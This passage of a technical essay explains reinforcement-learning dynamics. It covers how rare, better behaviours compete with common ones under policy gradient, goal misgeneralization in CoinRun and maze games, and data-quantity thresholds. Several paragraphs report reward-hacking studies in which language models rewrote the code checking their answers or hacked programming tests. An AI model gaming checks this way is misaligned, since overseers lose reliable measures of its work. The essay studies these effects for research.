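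The earlier example is much more extreme. If we treat all the useless behaviours as one and set the learning rate to 1, the common behaviour reaches a probability of 99% after about 220 steps. Its score keeps rising as the useless behaviours die out, which lowers the rare behaviour's probability to about one in 15 million. Since the push is proportional to probability, the rare behaviour then recovers extremely slowly and overtakes the common one after about 33 million steps. If the common behaviour had earned nothing, the rare one would have taken over in about 50,000 steps, so the common behaviour's reward makes the takeover take more than 600 times as long.

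The wait can be even longer in tasks with many situations and many successive choices. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes tasks in which the same method takes exponential time to make substantial progress, and attributes this to the best choice having a probability close to zero.

### Committing to the worse behaviour

Natural policy gradient, a faster method, drops the factor p_i. Its exact update adds the learning rate times r_i to each score, so the odds of one behaviour against another change by a fixed factor at each step, just as they do when selection acts on variants already present in a large population. With a learning rate of 1, the rare behaviour in the example overtakes the common one after about 14 steps.

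This speed depends on having the reward of every behaviour, but a real run has rewards only for the behaviours it has sampled. To keep its reward estimates correct on average, the method divides each sampled reward by the behaviour's probability, so a low probability makes the update very large. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first sample of the common behaviour raises its score by 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 5, which takes its probability from 1% to about 60%. The policy then samples and reinforces it more, and soon samples nothing else.

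| Update | What happens to the rare behaviour |
|---|---|
| Plain, exact, common behaviour earns nothing | Most likely behaviour after about 50,000 steps |
| Plain, exact | Overtakes the common one after about 33 million steps |
| Natural, exact | Overtakes the common one after about 14 steps |
| Natural, sampled, learning rate 0.1 | Never appears in about 999 runs out of 1,000 |

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this self-reinforcement committal behaviour. They used natural policy gradient to simulate a choice between two behaviours with rewards of 1 and 0. They subtracted a baseline of −1 from each reward, so even a reward of 0 reinforced the behaviour that received it. They ran the simulation 100 times at each of three learning rates. From the smallest rate to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended up with the behaviour that had a reward of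 0.

Another of their tests resembles the rare-against-common example. The best behaviour had a reward of 1 and a starting probability of about 0.6%, and the second best had a reward of 0.7 and a starting probability of about 12%. With a low baseline, some of the 15 runs settled on the second best. With the policy's own average reward as the baseline, all 15 reached the best, because a behaviour that earns only the average is not reinforced further. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that a baseline of this kind can guarantee that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy.

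A policy can commit permanently to one behaviour if it becomes certain too quickly. Suppose that each time the policy repeats a behaviour, it becomes less likely to choose anything else. If the chance of choosing anything else at step t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of choosing only that behaviour for T steps is 1/(T + 1). This falls towards zero as T grows, so the policy eventually tries something else. If the chance of choosing anything else instead starts at 1/2 and halves at every step, the probability of never trying anything else is about 29%, however long training lasts.

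Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that the plain softmax update is in the first situation and sampled natural policy gradient is in the second. They also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a method that cannot tell in advance which behaviour is best either always reaches it but converges no faster than 1/t, or converges faster but sometimes fails to reach it. Their analysis covers a single choice with noiseless rewards, but they point out that popular methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) build on the natural gradient, which may explain why results vary so much between random starts.

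Large steps alone do not cause permanent commitment. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the plain sampled update eventually reaches the best behaviour at any constant learning rate, and *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this to some policies whose behaviours share parameters, as they do in a neural network. But this can take longer than any realistic training budget allows, and in a run that stops after a million steps, a wait of 33 million steps looks the same as a permanent one.

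### Batch size, learning rate and exploration

A larger batch reduces noise in reinforcement learning, as it does in the supervised training of the previous sections, but it also gives more chances to find the rare behaviour. The number of attempts therefore plays a role much like mutation supply. In the example, a batch of 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of containing the rare behaviour, and a batch of 100,000 has about a 63% chance.

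Finding the rare behaviour is not enough, because the batch of 100,000 also contains about 1,000 cases of the common one, and the plain update still favours the common one by about 500 to 1. In clonal interference, by contrast, a large population that produces both types usually ends up with the fitter one. Mei and Dai's team note that with the natural update, any fixed batch size leaves some risk of committing to the worse behaviour. They recommend doing several independent runs and keeping the best. If each run fails 22% of the time, five runs all fail about once in 2,000 attempts. If 999 runs in 1,000 fail, an even chance of one success takes more than 600 runs.

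A smaller learning rate makes training more stable but slower. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) bounds the total reward that the plain update loses during training if the learning rate is small enough. The permitted rate shrinks with the square of the smallest gap between the best reward and any other, so halving that gap can require a learning rate four times smaller. Lattimore calls this requirement disappointing, and a less strict one may be enough. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) cites a result that the lost reward can grow much faster once the learning rate exceeds the gap between the best two rewards.

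An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability across behaviours. It adds −τ × ln p_i to the reward of each behaviour, where p_i is the behaviour's probability and τ sets the bonus's strength, so rarer behaviours get a larger bonus. With τ = 0.1, the rare behaviour's effective reward rises from 1 to 2.15 and the common one's from 0.5 to 0.96. But the update still multiplies each reward by the behaviour's probability, so the first update pushes the common behaviour about 440 times as strongly as the rare one, compared with about 500 times without the bonus.

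The bonus helps more later, because it grows as a behaviour becomes rarer, which keeps the policy from abandoning it. Mei and colleagues (2020) show that, with the bonus, training with exact updates converges much faster, to a policy in which each behaviour's probability is proportional to e^(r/τ). With only our three behaviours and τ = 0.1, the best one would end at about 99%. With a million useless alternatives, it would end at about 2%, because the bonus also keeps some probability on each of them. Switching off the bonus after a while can remove this distortion. Mei and colleagues also caution that an entropy bonus does not solve the exploration problem, because it ignores which behaviours' rewards are still uncertain.

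Chung and colleagues prove that keeping every behaviour's probability of being sampled high enough at each step prevents training from committing permanently to one behaviour. This is feasible with three behaviours but not for a language model, which can write more distinct answers than any run could sample.

### Starting rates in language models

The evidence from language models is limited. It comes mainly from a few 2026 papers on small or medium-sized models, and only one of them clearly tests a rare, better behaviour against a common, worse one.

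Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) ran the simplest test, in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation. They had first used ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model on example texts, to make the quotation more likely in some copies of each model and to suppress it in others. The table shows how often each copy produced the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

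| Model | Suppressed copy | Unmodified model | Boosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 8.0% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% → 0% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |

Comparisons within a row are the most informative because only the fine-tuning differs. They suggest that the starting rate has a strong effect. However, no other behaviour earned a comparable reward, so the experiment tests whether training finds a rare behaviour, not whether it prefers a common one.

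The starting rate also does not determine the outcome across tasks. On a competition mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9%, slightly above Qwen2-7B's rate for the quotation, but reached only 10.2%. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for five intermediate steps, the same model reached 92.2%. As with the combination lock, the rarity of the complete answer matters much less if training rewards partial progress. This result comes from one problem, though, and a copy of the model trained to avoid the answer never gave it, even with partial credit.

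In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. Even when the key is the right tool, it fails by chance one time in five. In about 5% of games, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After two failures with the key, trying it again wins about 35% of the time, while the hammer wins about 57%. The team controlled how rare the better choice was by changing how often the training games showed a player switching tools at this point.

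They then trained the models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which a model makes several attempts at the same problem and each attempt's reward counts relative to the group's average. If every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that group. When the switch appeared in one of 23 such decisions in the original games, 21 of 30 runs learned it. When it appeared in one of 232 or less often, none of 90 runs learned it, even though it had a higher reward, and training reduced its small initial probability by between a quarter and a half.

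Most runs learned the switch for all nine pairs of obstacle and tool that the team tested, or for none. The best predictor was the expected number of groups with at least one successful switch, which the team calculated from the model before reinforcement learning:

expected successful groups = sum over all groups of 1 − (1 − q)^N

Here q is the chance that one attempt switches and wins, and N is the number of attempts per group. When the expected number of successful groups was about 10, the chance of learning the switch was one in ten. It rose to one in two at 35 and nine in ten at 80.

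This explains why larger groups did worse on the same budget. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 256, there are only 400 groups, and the lock has changed in only about 20 of them, so one run in ten learned the switch, compared with nine in ten for groups of 4. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each raised the success rate from one run in ten to ten in ten. No run had learned the one-in-232 switch, but 15 of 20 did with four to eight times the budget. The team fitted its curve to the same 400 runs that it describes, so the good match is weaker evidence than an accurate prediction of new runs would be.

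Training needed two to three times as many successful groups with a lower learning rate, and about one and a half times as many with a strong penalty for moving away from the original model. A low learning rate can therefore protect against committing to the wrong behaviour, but it can also waste the few successes of the right one. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the threshold of 35 is specific to this game.

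Two other papers concern reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and let them rewrite the code that checked their answers. Cheating earned the same reward as an honest solution, but it could also work on puzzles the model couldn't solve. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The team then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles.

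In a separate test with 2,000 examples, models that had seen cheating in 5% of them started cheating later than models that had seen it in 10% or 20%, as we would expect if the starting rate matters. But all the fine-tuned models in the main experiment cheated at a rate near zero when reinforcement learning began, and Llama3.1-8B stayed there throughout. Models with measured rates near zero can still have very different true rates, and some models may also be harder to push towards cheating.

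*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on the starting rate. It reports 325 runs training Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach the point where at least half of the attempts were hacks. Repeated runs of the same setup also differed. Hacking came earlier when training started with the easy problems, possibly because honest solutions to the hard problems left until later were too rare to compete.

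Deng and colleagues also found that more attempts per problem can make hacking start earlier, whereas larger groups made the puzzle-game models less likely to learn the switch. The puzzle-game experiment fixed the total number of attempts, so larger groups meant fewer groups. The programming runs probably included more attempts in total, and so more chances to find a hack.

They then built a simulator that starts from each problem's initial rates of hacking and honest success and models how success on one problem changes behaviour on others. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted when hacking would typically begin in eight new setups of the larger model, with an average error of about 11%. Estimating this from five real runs of each new setup gave an error of about 24%.

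## An agent that learned the wrong goal: the role of data quantity

In the reinforcement-learning examples so far, the rarer behaviour earned more reward, but the model hardly ever tried it. Two goals can also earn the same reward, because they lead to the same behaviour in every training situation. The bias of the network and the training method then determines which goal the agent learns. The amount of data needed to distinguish the two goals depends on how often they lead to different behaviour.

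### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated such a tie in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, which vary a great deal, but the team always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

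Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. In training, moving right and getting the coin had always led to the same reward, and the agent had apparently learned to move right. When the team let the agent pass through the wall at the end, it kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

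An agent that ignores the coin still hits it fairly often, so the success rate alone can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later repetition of the experiment, the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent therefore probably collected most of its coins in passing.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralization became much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. If these agents also trained on 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels. An agent that only moves right would collect the coin in perhaps 55% of those and miss the reward in the other 900 or so.

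An agent can learn to pursue the coin even if training places it in only part of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level also went for coins placed anywhere else.

### How many examples reverse the odds

Suppose that training ends at each goal with the probability that a Bayesian calculation gives it. The function prior supplies the odds before training. Each training example then multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two goals assign to the correct outcome. If both assign it the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the example changes nothing, so only distinguishing examples count:

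odds after training = prior odds × e^(n × d)

Here n is the number of distinguishing examples and d is the average gain in fit per example, in nats. If the intended goal always predicts the correct outcome and the other goal predicts it half the time, d is ln 2, or about 0.7, and each distinguishing example doubles the odds of the intended goal.

If the prior odds are a million to one against the intended goal, that goal needs a total gain of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, to reach even odds. At 0.7 nats per distinguishing example, the odds reverse after about 20 of them. The last two columns show how many training examples are needed to get 20 distinguishing ones when they make up 2% or 0.01% of the data.

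| Prior odds against the intended goal | Distinguishing examples needed | Total examples at 2% | Total examples at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 10 | 500 | 100,000 |
| 1 million to 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| 10¹² to 1 | 40 | 2,000 | 400,000 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 | 329 | about 16,000 | 3.3 million |

Another million levels with the coin at the end would not change the odds that an agent learns to go for the coin rather than the end of the level. This is why the first CoinRun agent could train on 100,000 levels without learning to go for the coin.

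The formula has the same form as the one for long-run odds in a small population, with n × d in place of 2NΔs. The number of distinguishing examples corresponds to population size, and the gain per example to the difference in fitness. The prior odds, like a difference in phenotype frequency, enter the formula only through their logarithm.

However, evidence accumulates during training, whereas selection in a population of constant size does not become more sensitive to the difference between two phenotypes as generations pass. More time brings the population closer to its long-run odds of having each phenotype but doesn't change those odds. Collecting more examples that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one is therefore like enlarging the population rather than waiting longer.

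The calculation also implies that 2% should be far more than enough. At 0.7 nats each, 900 distinguishing levels would overcome prior odds of about 10²⁷⁰ to 1. Either the prior odds against the coin are enormous, which is possible in a network with many weights, or each level contributes much less than 0.7 nats, or training does not follow the formula closely.

### When rare levels are too rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied the same problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) without assuming anything about prior odds. They call the unintended goal a proxy goal. A level is distinguishing if some behaviour that is perfect for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible reward.

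Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, a share α of training levels is distinguishing, and training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is at most ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly. Such a policy loses no reward on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α, which is within ε.

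For example, with α at 1% and ε at 2%, the training reward does not rule out the wrong goal. If 90% of the levels after training are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the average reward of a policy with the wrong goal is then more than 0.45 below the best possible. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. A policy with the intended goal also passes the test, so the bias of the network and the training method must determine which policy training produces.

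To see what happens in practice, the team built three maze games.

- In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies in the same place as a dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for opening chests and needs a key for each. Most training levels have many more chests than keys, so collecting every key is a good strategy until keys become plentiful.

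They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training drew new levels from this fixed mixture throughout. The resulting agents pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Langosco and colleagues' 2% for CoinRun falls between these values, so no single threshold seems to apply to all games.

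### Choosing levels by regret

Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. Minimax regret means choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. During training, a program called the adversary looks for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those.

A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. The adversary therefore selects levels with the cheese elsewhere for as long as the mouse ignores it. Suppose one level in 1,000 is distinguishing and the agent trains on batches of 1,000. Ordinary training supplies about one distinguishing level per batch. If selection raises their share to 20%, each batch supplies 200. Selection doesn't change the network's prior preference for the corner, but it raises the average regret from acting on that preference.

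Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if the adversary is perfect. An agent that can see the whole level could behave perfectly in each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including mixtures of only distinguishing levels. Ordinary training limits only the average shortfall, which can stay low if most levels are easy.

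The adversary has to select for high regret, not just low reward. An adversary that looked for low reward could keep choosing unsolvable mazes, where regret is zero because no policy can do any better.

The team tested two kinds of realistic, imperfect adversary. One stores high-regret levels and replays them, and a more advanced one also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every version led to the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The advanced adversary led to the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, but only when it had the exact best possible reward for each level.

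Without that information, the adversary has to estimate the best possible reward from the highest reward the agent has earned in the level. This method failed in Keys and Chests, where the advanced adversary did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels in this game contain few chests, so the agent rarely earns a high reward there by chance, and its estimated regret stays low. This is much like a model's failure to sample a rare behaviour.

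An adversary also cannot select distinguishing levels that do not exist. In the main experiments, its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the team allowed such edits, the advanced adversary could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even if the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels. The method also needs a reward that is correct in these unusual levels, which designers may not have considered when they wrote the reward.

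### When more data favours the unwanted solution

In CoinRun, training on more levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one helps the agent learn the intended goal. The same trade-off can also work against designers, because the solution that fits the training data best is not always the one they want.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies in-context learning, in which a trained network picks up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. In one setting, each of D urns holds a different mixture of ball types. A training sequence consists of balls drawn from one urn, and the network has to predict the next ball. A memorizing solution works out which of the D training urns the balls came from, while a generalizing solution allows for any mixture and relies mainly on the counts so far.

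Memorizing predicts the training sequences better, but it requires storing every urn, so it becomes more complex as D grows. With a moderate number of urns, the networks first generalized and then, after further training, switched to memorizing. The team predicted the switch with

log odds of memorizing = γ × N^c × (loss advantage) − (complexity penalty)

where N is the number of training steps, γ and c are fitted constants, and the loss advantage is how much better memorizing predicts a training sequence on average. A third fitted constant controls how the penalty grows with complexity, which the team estimated by compressing the code and data that each solution needs.

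The exponent c is below 1, so evidence grows more slowly than the number of steps. If c were 0.5, halving the loss advantage would make the switch take four times as long instead of twice. Adding urns increases the complexity penalty, and with enough urns the two solutions also make similar predictions. The formula therefore implies that the time to the switch grows faster than the number of urns, and it did in the experiments.

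With only these three constants, the formula predicted the networks' outputs closely. Across many combinations of network width, sequence length and task size, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in a linear regression task, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' predictions in the urn task. Wider networks memorized more, which the formula explains by a smaller complexity penalty. However, two solutions account for most of the behaviour in these tasks, so it is unclear how well the approach would work in a task with many plausible solutions.

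Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, varied the amount of training data directly. Their networks judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The colour of the digit usually matched the answer, so a network could use it as a shortcut. With few images, the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to the shape of the digit. The predicted switching point is

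images needed = (difference in complexity) / (difference in average loss per image)

Making colour a less reliable guide, which adds distinguishing images, brought the switch forward.

In another version, the images also carried small watermark patterns, which predicted the answer well in training but would not do so elsewhere. The networks used the digit's shape when they had a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks when they had more. Giving them more patterns to learn delayed this second switch. Across all variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the real networks switched gradually rather than all at once.

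This agreement is less surprising than it looks because Marty and colleagues' prediction already includes how quickly the network learns. They measured the complexity of each feature by the extra loss a network accumulates while learning to use that feature alone.

Their formula also qualifies the rule that only the number of distinguishing examples matters, because fewer are needed when they are rarer. Suppose that the shape rule is always right and takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule. If colour is wrong on 10% of images, a colour rule that allows for this error rate loses 0.47 bits per image on average, so the switch to the shape rule takes about 2,100 images, of which 210 are distinguishing. If colour is wrong on only 1%, the switch takes about 12,400 images, of which 124 are distinguishing. Each mistake adds more to the loss in the second case because the colour rule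 predicts with greater confidence. This does not happen in CoinRun, where an agent cannot lose more than the whole reward in a level.

### Is the agent a Bayesian sampler?

Reinforcement learning adjusts one set of weights step by step, and the agent's own behaviour determines what data it collects. One objection to this arithmetic is therefore that training does not sample goals from a probability distribution.

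Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, address part of the objection by constructing a Bayesian calculation for reinforcement learning. They replace the fit to the data with regret, so the probability of a policy is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−n × regret), where n is the total number of attempts. They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of weight settings around a solution shrinks as we demand a regret closer to that solution's own. A larger coefficient means a more complex solution. The calculation favours a simple policy with higher regret until n reaches the value at which

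n / ln n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

Regret is an average over all levels, so the difference in regret is proportional to the share of distinguishing levels. The next table uses a complexity difference of 10 and a loss of 0.5 in each distinguishing level, both invented for illustration.

| Share of distinguishing levels | Attempts before the switch | Distinguishing attempts among them |
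|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 650 | about 130 |
| 2% | about 9,100 | about 180 |
| 0.2% | about 117,000 | about 230 |

When distinguishing levels are 100 times rarer, training needs about 180 times as much data in total, but less than twice as many attempts at distinguishing levels. The number of those attempts still matters most, but ordinary levels slightly increase the number needed because the complexity penalty grows with the logarithm of all the data.

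The team tested the theory on a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner with no inner walls. In one run, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner but passed through the cheese if it could on the way, and only later went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity rose. The simple corner-seeking policy came first even though most levels penalized it.

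This supports the predicted order of solutions, but not their predicted probabilities. Elliott and colleagues state that nobody has yet worked out how these probabilities relate to the policies SGD ends at.

The calculation and ordinary reinforcement learning also differ in how they treat behaviour that the agent has never tried. The calculation judges a policy from attempts made by earlier policies, weighting each attempt by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it. If a policy would behave unlike anything in the data, all its weights are close to zero, and so is its estimated regret. With little data, the calculation therefore favours untried behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning cannot reinforce it. This difference disappears with enough data, but a real run may never collect enough.

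In the maze experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that substantially longer training made ordinary agents only slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish. This is another sign that the number of distinguishing levels may not be all that matters. If it were, training for longer on the same mixture should work as well as using a richer one.

Gradient noise could explain this. The Bayesian odds equal SGD's long-run odds at a temperature of 1/n, where n is now the total number of examples. SGD's actual temperature depends on its learning rate and batch size and does not fall as the network trains on more examples. A learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 50 and a gradient variance of 1 give a temperature of 0.001, which corresponds to 1,000 examples however long training continues. If 1% of examples are distinguishing, only 10 of them count, and their gain of 7 nats cannot reverse odds of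 a million to one. If 2% are, 20 count, which is just enough. The share of distinguishing examples would then decide the outcome, as it does in the theorem about rare levels. This argument is rough because the temperature formula assumes that training has reached its long-run balance.

It can also be hard to say which goals are competing, because a level that distinguishes one pair of goals may not distinguish another. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner of a maze. Almost every level then contradicted the goal "go to the exact corner", but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The goal "go to the upper right and look for cheese there" fits all of those levels, and only cheese outside the region could contradict it.

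An agent may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that chooses its moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions next to the end wall, whether or not there was a coin, while the actor ran through the wall. Adding levels that contradict the actor's apparent goal, "move right", would not necessarily correct the critic's, "reach the wall", at the same rate.
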